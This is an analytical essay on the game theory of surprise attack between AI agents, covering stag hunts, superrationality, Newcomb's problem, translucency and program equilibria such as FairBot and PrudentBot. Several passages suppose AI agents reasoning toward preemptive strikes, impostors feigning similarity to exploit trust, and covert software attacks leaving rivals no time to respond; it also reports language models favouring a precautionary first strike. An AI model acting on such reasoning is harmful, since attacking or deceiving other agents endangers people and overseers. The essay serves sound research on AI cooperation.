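A gap in the range of tastes also stops the spread of attacks. Suppose that 1 agent in 42 is aggressive, as before, but all the others have x between −0.5 and 0.5. The risk of meeting an aggressor would lead anyone with x above 1.3 to attack, but none of the other agents has an x that high, so the spread ends after one round. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, but so is restraint by everyone except the aggressors.

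The agents in between therefore determine whether a small chance of meeting an aggressor leads to general war. Nobody knows how the preferences of advanced AI agents would be distributed. Agents with similar training might resemble the second example more than the first, but they would also need to know that they were similar.

### Why it is not enough to know that the other is peaceful

*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two countries that are unsure about military technology, which might favour attack so strongly that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the balance between attack and defence.

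In the illustrative model, this would mean uncertainty about s. Suppose that each agent's estimate is within 0.01 of the true value, and that A's estimate is 0.8. A then knows that s is at most 0.81, below the 0.917 at which the prisoner's dilemma begins. B's estimate could be as high as 0.82, so A also knows that B can rule out any value above 0.83. Each further layer of reasoning about what the other agent knows raises this bound by 0.02. A is certain that the game is a stag hunt, certain that B is certain of it, and so on for six layers, but at the seventh the bound reaches 0.93 and A can no longer be certain.

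This remote doubt is enough to cause an attack. An agent with an estimate above 0.917 strikes whatever it expects its rival to do. An agent just below that threshold thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower, so it sees a nearly even chance that its rival will strike. An agent at 0.9 can tolerate only a 5 per cent chance of a strike, so it strikes too. The same reasoning then applies to agents with progressively lower estimates.

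Acharya and Ramsay prove that in their model the spread never stops, so neither country cooperates, however favourable its estimate. The payoffs in their stag hunt are the same wherever it occurs. In the illustrative model, restraint becomes safer as s falls, so the spread would stop at about 0.739, below which an agent can tolerate a 50% chance of being attacked. Two agents would both strike if their estimates were 0.8 but hold back if they were 0.7. If they instead read s from a single public source, the layers of doubt about each other's estimates would disappear, and mutual restraint at 0.8 would again be an equilibrium.

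Acharya and Ramsay offer the seven layers as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions about how their rivals see them. A real leader probably wouldn't reason through all seven.

In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated two civilisations in space that cannot communicate and that reason to a limited depth. On its turn a civilisation can attack, hide or do nothing, and an attack destroys any weaker civilisation within reach. A civilisation loses 1 point if it is destroyed. A selfish civilisation loses nothing for attacking, and a mildly moral one loses 0.1. A level-1 civilisation assumes that its rival acts at random, while a level-2 civilisation assumes that its rival reasons at level 1.

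In the main test, a strong civilisation fears that a weaker one will overtake it. A selfish strong civilisation always attacks if it thinks there is any chance of this. A mildly moral one at level 1 attacks more often as it becomes surer that its rival will overtake it. At level 2, if it knows that its rival is also mildly moral, it never attacks, because it realises that the rival would gain nothing from destroying a civilisation it had already overtaken. Kuusela and Roy then made each civilisation think its rival was equally likely to be selfish or mildly moral. The strong one attacked in up to 23 per cent of cases, mostly when it was sure that its rival would overtake it. The weak one hid in 30 to 50 per cent of cases, though it had almost never hidden when intentions were known.

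The margin of error on the 23 per cent is nearly 25 points either way, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The paper's title is also too strong. Deeper reasoning stopped the attacks when the rival's intentions were clear, but doubt about those intentions brought some attacks back. The strong civilisation also fears a later attack by a stronger rival, which Baliga and Sjöström, in their 2024 survey, call a motive for *preventive* war. Schelling described *preemptive* war, which is a response to an attack that seems imminent.

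Language models can produce similar arguments. In a repeated game described in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), some of their private reasoning favoured a precautionary first strike.

### Can peaceful agents recognise each other?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd is more hopeful. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), he accepts that a military build-up can reasonably frighten a rival, even one without psychological bias. But he also finds conditions in which states that only want security can reassure their rivals by not building up their forces. His later work, as Acharya and Ramsay summarise it, shows that gestures involving a sacrifice can reduce distrust to a manageable level even when it starts very high. Such a gesture works if an aggressive state would lose too much by imitating it.

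Kydd also argued that wars between two states that only want security are probably a small share of all conflicts, and that this share shrinks as information improves. A version of the illustrative model with two kinds of agent shows why. Suppose half of all agents are aggressive and always strike, and the other half have the ordinary payoffs at s = 0.8. Before choosing, each agent gets a report on whether its rival is aggressive.

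If reports are right 80 per cent of the time, a peaceful agent attacks even after a good report about its rival. There is still a 20 per cent chance that the rival is aggressive, and a 16 per cent chance that it is peaceful but has received a bad report and will attack. The total of 36 per cent is more than the 33 per cent risk the agent can tolerate. If reports are right 90 per cent of the time, the risk falls to 19 per cent and peaceful agents can act on good reports. Two of them then keep the peace 81 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent of all conflicts are between two peaceful agents. With 99 per cent accuracy, that share is below 1 per cent.

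Kydd and *Arms Races and Negotiations* reach different conclusions mainly because they assume different populations of agents. If every agent is either aggressive or clearly peaceful, a small number of aggressors is not enough to frighten the rest into attacking. If preferences vary continuously, there may always be an agent close enough to attacking that a little more fear would change its decision.

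Good reports and gestures that involve a sacrifice must both come before the encounter. Two strangers that meet only once may have no chance to make such a gesture. An agent that disarms to show goodwill may also lose its ability to retaliate, which raises s and makes it a more tempting target.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, separate three problems that are often all called "fear". *Mistrust* is uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do, such as Sparta's doubt about whether Athens meant to dominate its neighbours. *Misperception* is a mistake about what the rival has done, as when an officer acts more aggressively than his government intended. *Misunderstanding* is uncertainty about what the rival has seen or how much it trusts you. For example, Athens might have built ships to preserve the existing balance without realising that Sparta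 saw them as a threat.

When A and B act at the same time, only mistrust matters in the basic model. With the payoffs at s = 0.8, peace is possible if each side thinks the other is no more than one-third likely to be aggressive. If one side moves first and the other watches, the limit for the first mover rises to 65 per cent, because it can expect an aggressive move to provoke an aggressive reply. Misperception reduces this benefit. If the second side has a 30 per cent chance of mistaking restraint for aggression, the limit falls to 50 per cent. If that chance is above about 48 per cent, it would be better for both sides to move at the same time. These results for moving in turn assume that the second side can still reply after an aggressive move, which is reasonable for an arms purchase or a mobilisation, but not for a strike that destroys its target.

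Acemoglu and Wolitzky disagree with Kydd about longer relationships. If neither side knows how the other perceived its past moves, early mistakes can leave two peaceful sides in permanent conflict, even when mistakes are rare. If both know when a mistake has occurred, they eventually learn to trust each other.

### Would talking help?

A and B exchange no messages, but the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk would do little good in a game like this one. A does better when B holds back, whether or not A plans to strike, so it would say "peace" either way, and B would learn nothing from hearing it. The hunters in the original stag hunt don't have this problem, since a hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gains nothing if the other stays at his post. *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, a report on laboratory experiments, gives Aumann some support. Talk moved players towards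 the better equilibrium, but how well it worked depended on the payoffs.

Baliga and Sjöström answer that many players want both to influence their rival's choice and to know it in advance. In the model in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, each government can call itself a "hawk" or a "dove" before deciding whether to arm. Neither message directly affects payoffs or restricts what the government does next. Peaceful governments say "dove" truthfully. Very tough governments, which include all the aggressors, also say "dove", to catch peaceful rivals unarmed. Fairly tough governments, which want to match whatever the rival does, say "hawk".

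If both say "hawk", neither arms, since each has shown that it is not an aggressor. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", peaceful governments stay unarmed and very tough ones arm. A peaceful government therefore takes a risk when it trusts another dove. It is willing to do so because the fairly tough governments have identified themselves by saying "hawk", so fear of the toughest governments no longer spreads through them to the most peaceful.

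As aggressors become rarer, the probability of an arms race approaches zero, but they have to be very rare before it gets close. In the worked example, where 1 government in 42 is aggressive, Baliga and Sjöström's equations give at most a 48 per cent chance that neither government arms if they talk first, and no chance if they stay silent. With about 1 aggressor in 4,100, the chance if they talk is 83 per cent.

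The result also depends on how arming differs from attacking. In the arms race, a government that arms loses nothing more if its rival arms too, so a fairly tough government loses little by calling itself a hawk. An agent planning to strike at s = 0.8 would lose more. If nearly everyone said "dove" and held back, an agent that said "hawk" would provoke a war and get about 4.8 + x, but it could get about 8.6 + x by saying "dove" and then striking. Agents inclined to strike would therefore hide it, and this way of reaching near-certain peace would fail.

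Messages about intentions can't repair a faulty warning system either, as Baliga and Sjöström point out. Acharya and Ramsay find that talk often fails when the doubt is about military technology. If only one country can speak, no finite set of messages makes cooperation possible in their two main examples. They also prove that talk fails when each country can send one of two messages and the loss from attacking a peaceful rival is small compared with the gain from meeting an attack with an attack. With the illustrative payoffs, their proof would cover s = 0.9, where the loss is 0.2 and the gain is 3.9, but not s = 0.8, where the loss is 1.4 and the gain is 2.8.

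## Can two agents cooperate without communicating?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a stag hunt in which the two hunters have lost track of each other and must decide separately. A and B are in the same position at s = 0.8. At s = 0.95 their problem is harder, because each would gain by striking even if it were sure the other would hold back.

### Choosing between two equilibria

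An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if every player gets more from it than from any other equilibrium. At s = 0.8, mutual restraint gives each agent 10 and mutual attack gives each 4.8, so payoff dominance selects restraint. Risk dominance selects attack, because an agent loses 2.8 by holding back against a rival that attacks, but only 1.4 by attacking a rival that holds back. The two criteria select different equilibria when s is between 0.739 and 0.917, and both select restraint in the rest of the stag-hunt range.

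Neither criterion settles what A should do, because each depends on a guess about B. At s = 0.8, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 67 per cent likely to hold back too. An agent that knows nothing about its rival could reasonably assume even odds, but A knows that B also prefers peace. However, this should reassure A only if B expects A to hold back, which is uncertain.

Schelling noticed that people often solve such problems by using something the payoffs leave out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two hadn't agreed on a place or time. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon stands out, and each person can expect the other to notice this, even though it is no better a time to meet than eleven o'clock. Schelling called such an answer a *focal point*. He thought tacit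 limits in war worked the same way. Enemies can settle on "no gas" without discussing it, but "some gas" would require them to agree on how much, where and against whom.

Restraint is a plausible focal point for A and B, because both were holding back before they met and it is the simplest thing either can do. But a focal point works only if both sides find the same choice obvious. Schelling's respondents knew the same city. Two agents from different developers might have less in common, and one that had studied the theory of surprise attack might find a first strike the obvious move. A may also need to be very confident that B will hold back. To justify restraint, A must think this at least 40 per cent likely when s = 0.7, and 95 per cent likely when s = 0.9. If B were as likely to hold back as Schelling's respondents were to choose Grand Central Station, which a bare majority did, restraint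 would be justified at s = 0.7 but not at 0.8.

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a stag hunt for twenty people, which he calls Wolf's Dilemma after the friend who invented it. Each person sits alone in front of a button and gets $100 for pushing it. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter thought it was obvious that everyone should refrain, and was amazed when his friend said he would push. He then saw that a tiny doubt could spread among the players, as fear does in Schelling's argument, until everyone pushes. He called this "reverberant doubt".

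*The Origins of Virtue*, a popular book on the evolution of cooperation, concludes from the same game that "true logic leads you into collective disaster", but the payoffs don't support this. Refraining is better than a sure $100 as long as there is more than a 10 per cent chance that all nineteen others refrain. If they choose independently, refraining is still better when each is 11 per cent likely to push. A tiny doubt leads players to push only if something raises it above that level, such as the continuous range of tastes in Baliga and Sjöström's model. With one other player instead of nineteen, refraining would be better unless that player were more than 90 per cent likely to push.

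### The argument from symmetry

At s = 0.95, striking is dominant, so confidence that the other agent will hold back is no longer a reason to hold back too. The best-known argument for holding back anyway comes from Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) quotes a later restatement by J. V. Howard. Applied to A and B, the argument is as follows.

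1. Both agents are completely rational and know everything relevant about the situation, including each other's rationality.
2. They are in the same situation, with the same choices and payoffs.
3. Rational agents in the same situation reach the same conclusion, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum.
4. So either both agents will hold back or both will strike.
5. Each gets 10 if both hold back and 4.95 if both strike.
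6. So each should hold back.

Hofstadter reached the same conclusion. He calls players *superrational* if they are rational, rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on this, and so on. Such players see that they will all reason their way to the same choice, so each need only ask which choice would be best if everyone made it. Demski notes in an encyclopaedia entry on the idea that Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality. He worked through examples, and one can draw from them the principle that a player in a symmetric game should reason as if it controlled the other's policy as well as its own.

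Superrational players all use the same method to decide, and that method may include chance. In one of Hofstadter's examples, twenty people can each claim a billion dollars by telegram, but nobody gets anything if more than one telegram arrives. A superrational player rolls a twenty-sided die and sends a telegram only if a chosen number comes up. In the prisoner's dilemma, randomising doesn't help. If s = 0.95 and A and B each hold back with probability p, each has an expected payoff of 4.95 + p + 4.05p², which is highest when p is 1. Superrational agents also do best by holding back in the chicken version of the encounter, where identical agents that weren't superrational would each strike at random.

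The economist Ken Binmore has called the argument from symmetry a fallacy. He can accept the first four steps, since standard game theory also predicts that two rational players will make the same choice, which is to strike. He objects to the last step, which treats the two matching outcomes as if A could choose between them. To choose rationally, A has to compare striking with not striking while holding B's choice fixed, and striking does better. If something prevented A and B from choosing differently, they would be playing a different game, with only two possible outcomes.

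In reply, Hofstadter compares the players to people who have each divided 507 by 13 and sealed the answer in an envelope. Someone who corrects his answer from 49 to 39 will now expect the other envelopes to contain 39 too, although his correction didn't change them. In the same way, if A reasons its way to restraint, it should conclude that B has done so too. The argument therefore doesn't require A's choice to affect B's. But a division problem has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what anyone expects the others to write, and Binmore disputes that restraint is the correct answer here.

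### Two theories of rational choice

The dispute has the same form as *Newcomb's problem*, a famous puzzle in philosophy. A player sees $1,000 in a transparent box, next to an opaque box. The opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor forecast that the player would leave the $1,000, and nothing if it forecast that he would take it. The puzzle is whether he should take the $1,000, given that he can no longer change the contents of the opaque box.

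*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) argues that the two puzzles are the same. Lewis imagined two prisoners who are each offered $1,000, and who each receive $1 million if the other turns down his thousand. Each prisoner's choice then takes the place of the prediction in the other's Newcomb problem. No one has to make a prediction, as long as something the player can't influence tends to match his choice. The best example would be a replica of the player facing a replica of his situation. Another prisoner is a less exact replica, but Lewis thought he might be similar enough.

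People who disagree about Newcomb's problem usually disagree about how to evaluate a choice. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the choice an agent would be most pleased to learn it had made. It weights each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the choice, so the choice counts as evidence about what the other agent does. *Causal decision theory* recommends the choice with the best effects, holding fixed everything the choice cannot influence.

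Let q be the probability that B chooses as A does, whichever way A chooses. At s = 0.95, an evidential agent expects

holding back: 10q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 9.5q

striking: 4.95q + 10.4(1 − q) = 10.4 − 5.45q.

Holding back is better when 14.95q is more than 9.9, which means that q is above about 0.66.

| Chance that B chooses alike | Expected if A holds back | Expected if A strikes | Evidential theory | Causal theory |
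|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (exact copy) | 10 | 4.95 | Hold back | Strike |
| 75% | 7.6 | 6.3 | Hold back | Strike |
| 60% | 6.2 | 7.1 | Strike | Strike |
| 50% (no connection) | 5.3 | 7.7 | Strike | Strike |

The last column is the same in every row. For a causal theorist, A's choice has no effect on whether B holds back or strikes. Striking gains A 0.4 if B holds back and 4.45 if B strikes, so A should strike whatever the probabilities are. Lewis took this position, and would have betrayed a partner even if he had been certain that the partner would decide as he did.

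Lewis calculated that the two theories lead to different choices in his own example once the partners are more than 50.05 per cent likely to choose alike, because a thousand dollars is so small compared with a million. The threshold is higher for A and B because holding back is so damaging when the other agent strikes. For any s above 0.5, the threshold is (22s − 11)/(21s − 5), which is 0.56 at s = 0.8 and reaches a maximum of only 0.69 when a first strike is certain to succeed.

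In a stag hunt, causal and evidential theory can agree. At s = 0.8, a causal agent that expects to hold back against its exact copy can expect the copy to hold back too, and then has no reason to strike. But if it expects to strike, it can expect the copy to do the same, and then has no reason to hold back. The copies will make the same choice, but causal theory allows either one. An evidential agent holds back, because it gets 10 if both hold back and 4.8 if both strike.

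Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis had not followed his own points to their conclusion. Leslie imagines a universe with two matching halves and an exact double of himself in the other half. If he throws a stone, his double is certain to throw one too. He says that he "quasi-causes" the second throw, and that this ensures it as well as real causation would. On this view, A can ensure that its copy holds back by holding back itself. A causal theorist can reply that if A holds back, it can be sure that its copy will too, but it doesn't cause the copy to do so, because the program and inputs they share determine both choices.

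The payoffs don't settle the matter either. Two evidential agents that are copies of each other get 10 each, and two causal agents get 4.95 each. But each causal agent faced a striker and would have got only 0.5 by holding back. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas* (Schmidt-Petri, 2004) uses Lewis's comparison in the other direction. Game theory recommends defection in a single prisoner's dilemma, so if the two puzzles are the same, one should take the thousand when Newcomb's problem arises only once. This won't persuade anyone who rejects that advice about the prisoner's dilemma, as evidential theorists do when the players are alike enough.

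### How alike must they be?

Exact copies are the easiest case for restraint, but most encounters would be between agents that are only partly alike. LaVictoire and colleagues quote Binmore's 1987 remark that a player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently. Otherwise, Binmore says, the player is like the bridge expert who usually loses and complains that he would have won if the others had played correctly.

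Hofstadter's own test shows that ordinary people are far from superrational. He invited twenty friends to play a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the others, and told them that they were all about equally bright. Each pair would get $3 apiece if both cooperated and $1 apiece if both defected. If only one defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. Some cooperated for reasons unrelated to symmetry. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want to go on record as a defector.

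Each cooperator in this group had made the same choice as only 5 of the 19 others, while each defector had made the same choice as 13. The average of these two rates is 47 per cent, slightly worse than a coin toss, so even an evidential decision theorist who had known these figures would have defected. The result shows that intelligence and a shared predicament may produce no useful correlation between players' choices. It doesn't refute Hofstadter's argument, which concerns players who all accept it.

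A and B may also face different problems. Suppose that A's first strikes succeed 95 per cent of the time and B's only 50 per cent. Striking is then dominant for A, but B would rather hold back if A does, so the second premise of the argument from symmetry is false. Evidential reasoning can still favour restraint. On that reasoning, A should hold back if B is more than about 66 per cent likely to make the same choice, which is almost the same threshold as before. But A has lost the simplest reason to expect the same choice from B, because B is no longer working on the same problem.

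A difference in goals may be less of an obstacle to cooperation than a difference in weapons. One agent might want to prove theorems and the other to build ships, and they could still reason in the same way about whether to attack. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* extends superrationality to agents in distant parts of the universe that have different values. When an agent takes the others' values into account, its choice is evidence that they do the same for it. But A needs grounds for thinking that B decides in this way, and an agent with a different goal may also have a different way of making decisions.

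*What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, a technical note on superrational cooperation, separates two questions that q combines: how likely the two choices are to be linked, so that they must match, and what the rival would do if they were not linked. With the payoffs at s = 0.95, an evidential agent that thinks an unlinked rival would certainly strike should hold back only if a link is more than 47 per cent likely. The threshold falls to 32 per cent if the agent thinks an unlinked rival is equally likely to strike or hold back, and to 7.4 per cent if it thinks an unlinked rival would certainly hold back. The note leaves open how an agent should estimate what an unlinked rival would do.

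If agents hold back against rivals that seem to reason as they do, an impostor can gain by appearing to reason the same way and then striking. An impostor gets 10.4 from a trusting rival, compared with the 10 that two honest agents get from each other. An honest evidential agent still does better to hold back when impostors make up as much as 53 per cent of the rivals that look like copies. But impostors do better than honest agents in any such population, so if agents or their makers copy whatever succeeds, the impostors' share is likely to grow until it passes that limit.

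Hofstadter argues that a superrational player can't get away with exploiting its copy's trust, because the copy will have decided to do the same. He compares the player to one of two music lovers with identical tastes, who plans to go to the better of two concerts and hopes the other will go to the second and report on it. The more alike their tastes are, the more useful the report would be, but the less likely the friend is to go to the second concert. This reasoning holds between true copies, but it doesn't protect a player from an agent that was built to resemble a copy and decides by other means.

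An agent that holds back because its rival resembles it is staking its survival on that resemblance, but striking is dangerous too. If B is 70 per cent likely to choose alike at s = 0.95, an evidential agent estimates a 28.5 per cent chance of being destroyed if it holds back and a 36.5 per cent chance if it strikes, because a strike would probably mean that B is striking as well. A can't check the 70 per cent figure against experience because it meets B only once, and a modest error could make striking the safer choice. An agent that could read its rival's code might do much better than guess.

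### If the other might notice

Causal theorists reject restraint at s = 0.95 because B's choice doesn't depend on A's. That reason would fail if B's choice depended even slightly on A's. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) point out that game theory usually treats players as opaque, meaning that a player can change its plan without affecting what anyone else does. They call a player *translucent* if it believes that others might notice such a change and respond.

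Halpern and Pass give the example of two firms deciding whether to sue each other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued brings a large penalty p. Each firm must discuss its decision with its board, and the decision leaks with probability ε. If a firm thinks its rival would respond to a leak by suing, its expected penalty from suing is pε, so it does better not to sue when pε is greater than r. They remark that two countries might therefore both benefit from spying on each other.

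The same calculation applies to A and B. Suppose that A is sure B will hold back unless B notices that A is about to strike, in which case B will strike too. If the probability of this is α, then at s = 0.95 A gets 10 by holding back, and by striking it expects

10.4(1 − α) + 4.95α = 10.4 − 5.45α.

Holding back is better when α, the chance of discovery, is more than 0.4/5.45, or about 7.34 per cent. This threshold is low because a successful surprise adds only 0.4 to A's peace payoff, while a discovered plan reduces it by more than 5. If early warning always let B land its strike first, a 3.7 per cent chance would be enough.

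This is the same 7.4 per cent that an evidential agent needs when it thinks an unlinked rival would hold back. But here A's plan causes B to strike, so a causal theorist can accept the argument. The argument also doesn't require the agents to resemble each other.

It does require trust. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, add a second belief to the model, the probability β that the other player will cooperate if it notices nothing. At s = 0.95, A does better to hold back when

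α > (4.45 − 4.05β) / 5.45β.

If A thinks B is 90 per cent likely to hold back, the chance of discovery must be at least 16 per cent to deter A from attacking. If A thinks B is 80 per cent likely to hold back, the chance of discovery must be at least 28 per cent. If A thinks B is less than about 47 per cent likely to hold back, even certain discovery would not deter A, because B is too likely to attack anyway.

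False alarms also weaken the effect. If B had a 5 per cent chance of mistaking A's restraint for a planned strike and attacking, a real plan by A would need at least a 16 per cent chance of discovery to make restraint the better choice, even if A otherwise trusted B completely. Spying therefore helps to keep the peace only if spies are considerably more likely to detect a planned attack than to mistake restraint for one.

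Halpern and Pass also prove a general result about which choices remain reasonable when players may hold any beliefs about how others would respond to a change of plan. They rule out a choice if its best payoff is lower than the worst payoff of some alternative, and repeat the test on the remaining choices. At s = 0.2, this rules out striking, which brings at most 4.2, while holding back brings at least 8. At s = 0.95, it rules out neither choice, because restraint can bring 10, which is more than the 4.95 a striker might get, and striking can bring 10.4. Translucency therefore makes restraint a reasonable choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but not necessarily the only one.

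Capraro and Halpern developed their model to explain why people often cooperate in anonymous experiments, where no one can see them. They suggest that people carry over beliefs from daily life, where a guilty face may give a plan away. They cite research by Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. In the model, only the player's belief matters, so someone who wrongly thinks he is transparent will cooperate as readily as someone who rightly thinks so.

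An AI agent might leak its plans by moving weapons or buying computing power, but its rival would have to discover them early enough to respond. An attack through software might need little visible preparation and leave the rival no time to respond. An agent that knew this about its own attack would have no reason to make the liars' mistake, and at s = 0.95 it would lose this reason for restraint.

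## Can agents that read each other's code cooperate in a single encounter?

At s = 0.95, A does better by striking whatever B does, because A's choice cannot change B's. But if B reads A's program before acting, B's move can depend on what that program would do. A might then do better by not striking, even under causal decision theory.

### Programs that cooperate with their copies

A computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses this fact to define a game in which players submit programs instead of choosing moves. Each program receives the other's code and then makes a move, and the players get the payoffs for that pair of moves. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Other writers call this kind of game an open-source game, and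 *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses it to study programs that language models write.

The simplest peaceful program attacks unless the other program is identical to it. McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) each devised it long before Tennenholtz used it, and later writers named it CliqueBot. It has to compare the other program's code with its own, but nobody needs to give it a copy of its own code. Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own code.

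If both agents submit CliqueBot at s = 0.95, each gets 10. If A submits anything else, B's CliqueBot detects the difference and strikes, so A gets at most 4.95. Neither gains by changing its program, so two agents in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can both refrain from striking in equilibrium. A's choice of program affects what B does, so A doesn't have to treat its choice as evidence about B, as it does in Hofstadter's argument from symmetry.

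But CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies, so one extra space in the code is enough to make two otherwise identical programs attack each other. Howard wrote his version in BASIC, while McAfee wrote his as a mathematical formula. LaVictoire and colleagues note that the two versions would have attacked each other. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to know in advance which programs to expect, so two agents from developers who had never been in contact would have no such list.

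### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents FairBot, a program designed to work out for itself whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will hold back against it. It holds back if it finds one and strikes otherwise. The proofs use the standard axioms of arithmetic, which can express facts about programs as facts about numbers. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never holds back against an agent that strikes it.

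When two FairBots meet, each holds back only if it can prove that the other will, so peace and mutual attack both look consistent. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev showed that they hold back. His argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Suppose the axioms prove, for some statement X, that if X is provable then X is true. Löb's theorem is that the axioms then prove X itself. The axioms can therefore prove "if X is provable then X is true" only when they also prove X, which is surprising because the claim sounds harmless for any X.

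Now let F be the statement "the first FairBot holds back" and G the statement "the second FairBot holds back".

1. If F is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and holds back, so G is true.
2. If G is provable, the first FairBot finds the proof and holds back, so F is true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "F and G" can extract a proof of each. So if "F and G" is provable, it is true.
4. Step 3 follows from the code of the two programs, so the axioms can prove it.
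5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove "F and G".
6. Each FairBot finds the proof and holds back.

Löb's theorem avoids an endless regress because its proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, both FairBots hold back." Suppose L is provable. Then the axioms can prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof that both FairBots hold back. By step 3, both then do hold back. This reasoning proves that if L is provable, both FairBots hold back, which is L itself. L is therefore provable, so both FairBots hold back.

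A real program can't search forever, but the result also holds for FairBots that check only proofs up to a fixed length, if the limit is high enough. The two programs can also differ. A FairBot written in BASIC cooperates with one written as a formula, and they can even use different axioms if those axioms have enough in common.

The same theorem can also lead to mutual attack. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* studies FairBot's mirror image, CupodBot, which holds back unless it can prove that the other program will strike. Two CupodBots attack each other, even though each holds back by default. The six steps above work just as well with "strikes" in place of "holds back", so each finds a proof that the other will strike.

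Nobody knew what FairBot and CupodBot would do to each other until the same paper settled the question for the axioms it uses. Swapping "strike" and "hold back" throughout FairBot's code produces CupodBot, and the axioms treat the two moves alike, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never holds back against a striker, so FairBot strikes and CupodBot holds back. At s = 0.95, FairBot gets 10.4 and CupodBot gets 0.5.

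### Why PrudentBot attacks the harmless

FairBot also holds back against a program that never strikes. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake, since that program would hold back even if FairBot struck it. Their PrudentBot therefore holds back only if it can prove that the other program will hold back against PrudentBot and would strike a program that always strikes. A program that never strikes fails the second condition, so PrudentBot strikes it. PrudentBot holds back against FairBot and copies of itself.

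PrudentBot's second proof, that FairBot strikes an agent that always strikes, needs stronger axioms. FairBot strikes that agent because it finds no proof that the agent will hold back. The absence of such a proof depends on FairBot's axioms being consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that axioms like these cannot prove their own consistency. PrudentBot therefore also assumes that FairBot's axioms are consistent.

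Barasz and colleagues use a joke about the common cold to defend the attack on harmless programs. A cold virus could mutate and make its host much sicker but almost never does, yet few people feel they should repay the virus by infecting their friends.

Being harmless therefore offers no protection in a meeting between armed agents. PrudentBot attacks an agent that would never have hurt it, and at s = 0.95 it gains 0.4 by doing so. The same rule is wrong for the game at s = 0.8, where attacking a harmless agent yields 8.6 and leaving it alone yields 10, so FairBot does better there.

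No program is best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write another that strikes X and holds back against everyone else. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which holds back only if it can prove that the other program would hold back against a program that always strikes. TrollBot therefore strikes both FairBot and PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues doubt that such a program would arise naturally, but an agent designed to find easy victims might use a similar test.

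Even simple programs can be very hard to analyse. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* describes a program that strikes CupodBot and holds back against everything else. It holds back against FairBot because its search for a proof that it faces CupodBot fails. To hold back in return, FairBot must prove, within its own length limit, that this search fails. Whether a short enough proof exists depends on an unsolved problem in logic, so nobody knows whether FairBot would strike.

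### Cooperation by simulation

An agent could predict its rival's move by running the rival's program instead of proving what it will do. But if both agents do this, A simulates B, which simulates A, and so on, and neither ever reaches a decision. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple way to stop this. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its move.

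Suppose both agents use this rule with ε at 5 per cent. Each program in the chain has a 5 per cent chance of holding back without running a simulation, which ends the chain. The chain averages 19 simulations and has about a 0.6 per cent chance of reaching 100. The last program holds back, the one that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both agents therefore hold back, even though about 90 per cent of the time both run a simulation first.

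A sure striker gains little against this program. At s = 0.95, the program holds back with probability ε and otherwise copies the strike, so the striker expects

10.4ε + 4.95(1 − ε) = 4.95 + 5.45ε.

With ε at 5 per cent, this is 5.2, compared with 10 from peace. A larger ε saves computation but leaves the program more exposed.

| ε | Average number of simulations | Sure striker gets | Simulating program gets |
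|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 5% | 19 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 4 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 7.7 | 2.7 |

Striking is worse than peace unless ε is above about 93 per cent. Repetition can't deter an attack that destroys its victim (see the second section). Oesterheld's program avoids this problem because a simulated attack destroys no one. Its rule resembles tit for tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move in a repeated game, except that the earlier rounds are simulated.

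Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, think simulating the other agent is more practical than proving how it will behave. It may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do, but it is possible to run the network. Simulation is harder with three agents, since each simulation may start two more and the number can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that they agree on when to stop.

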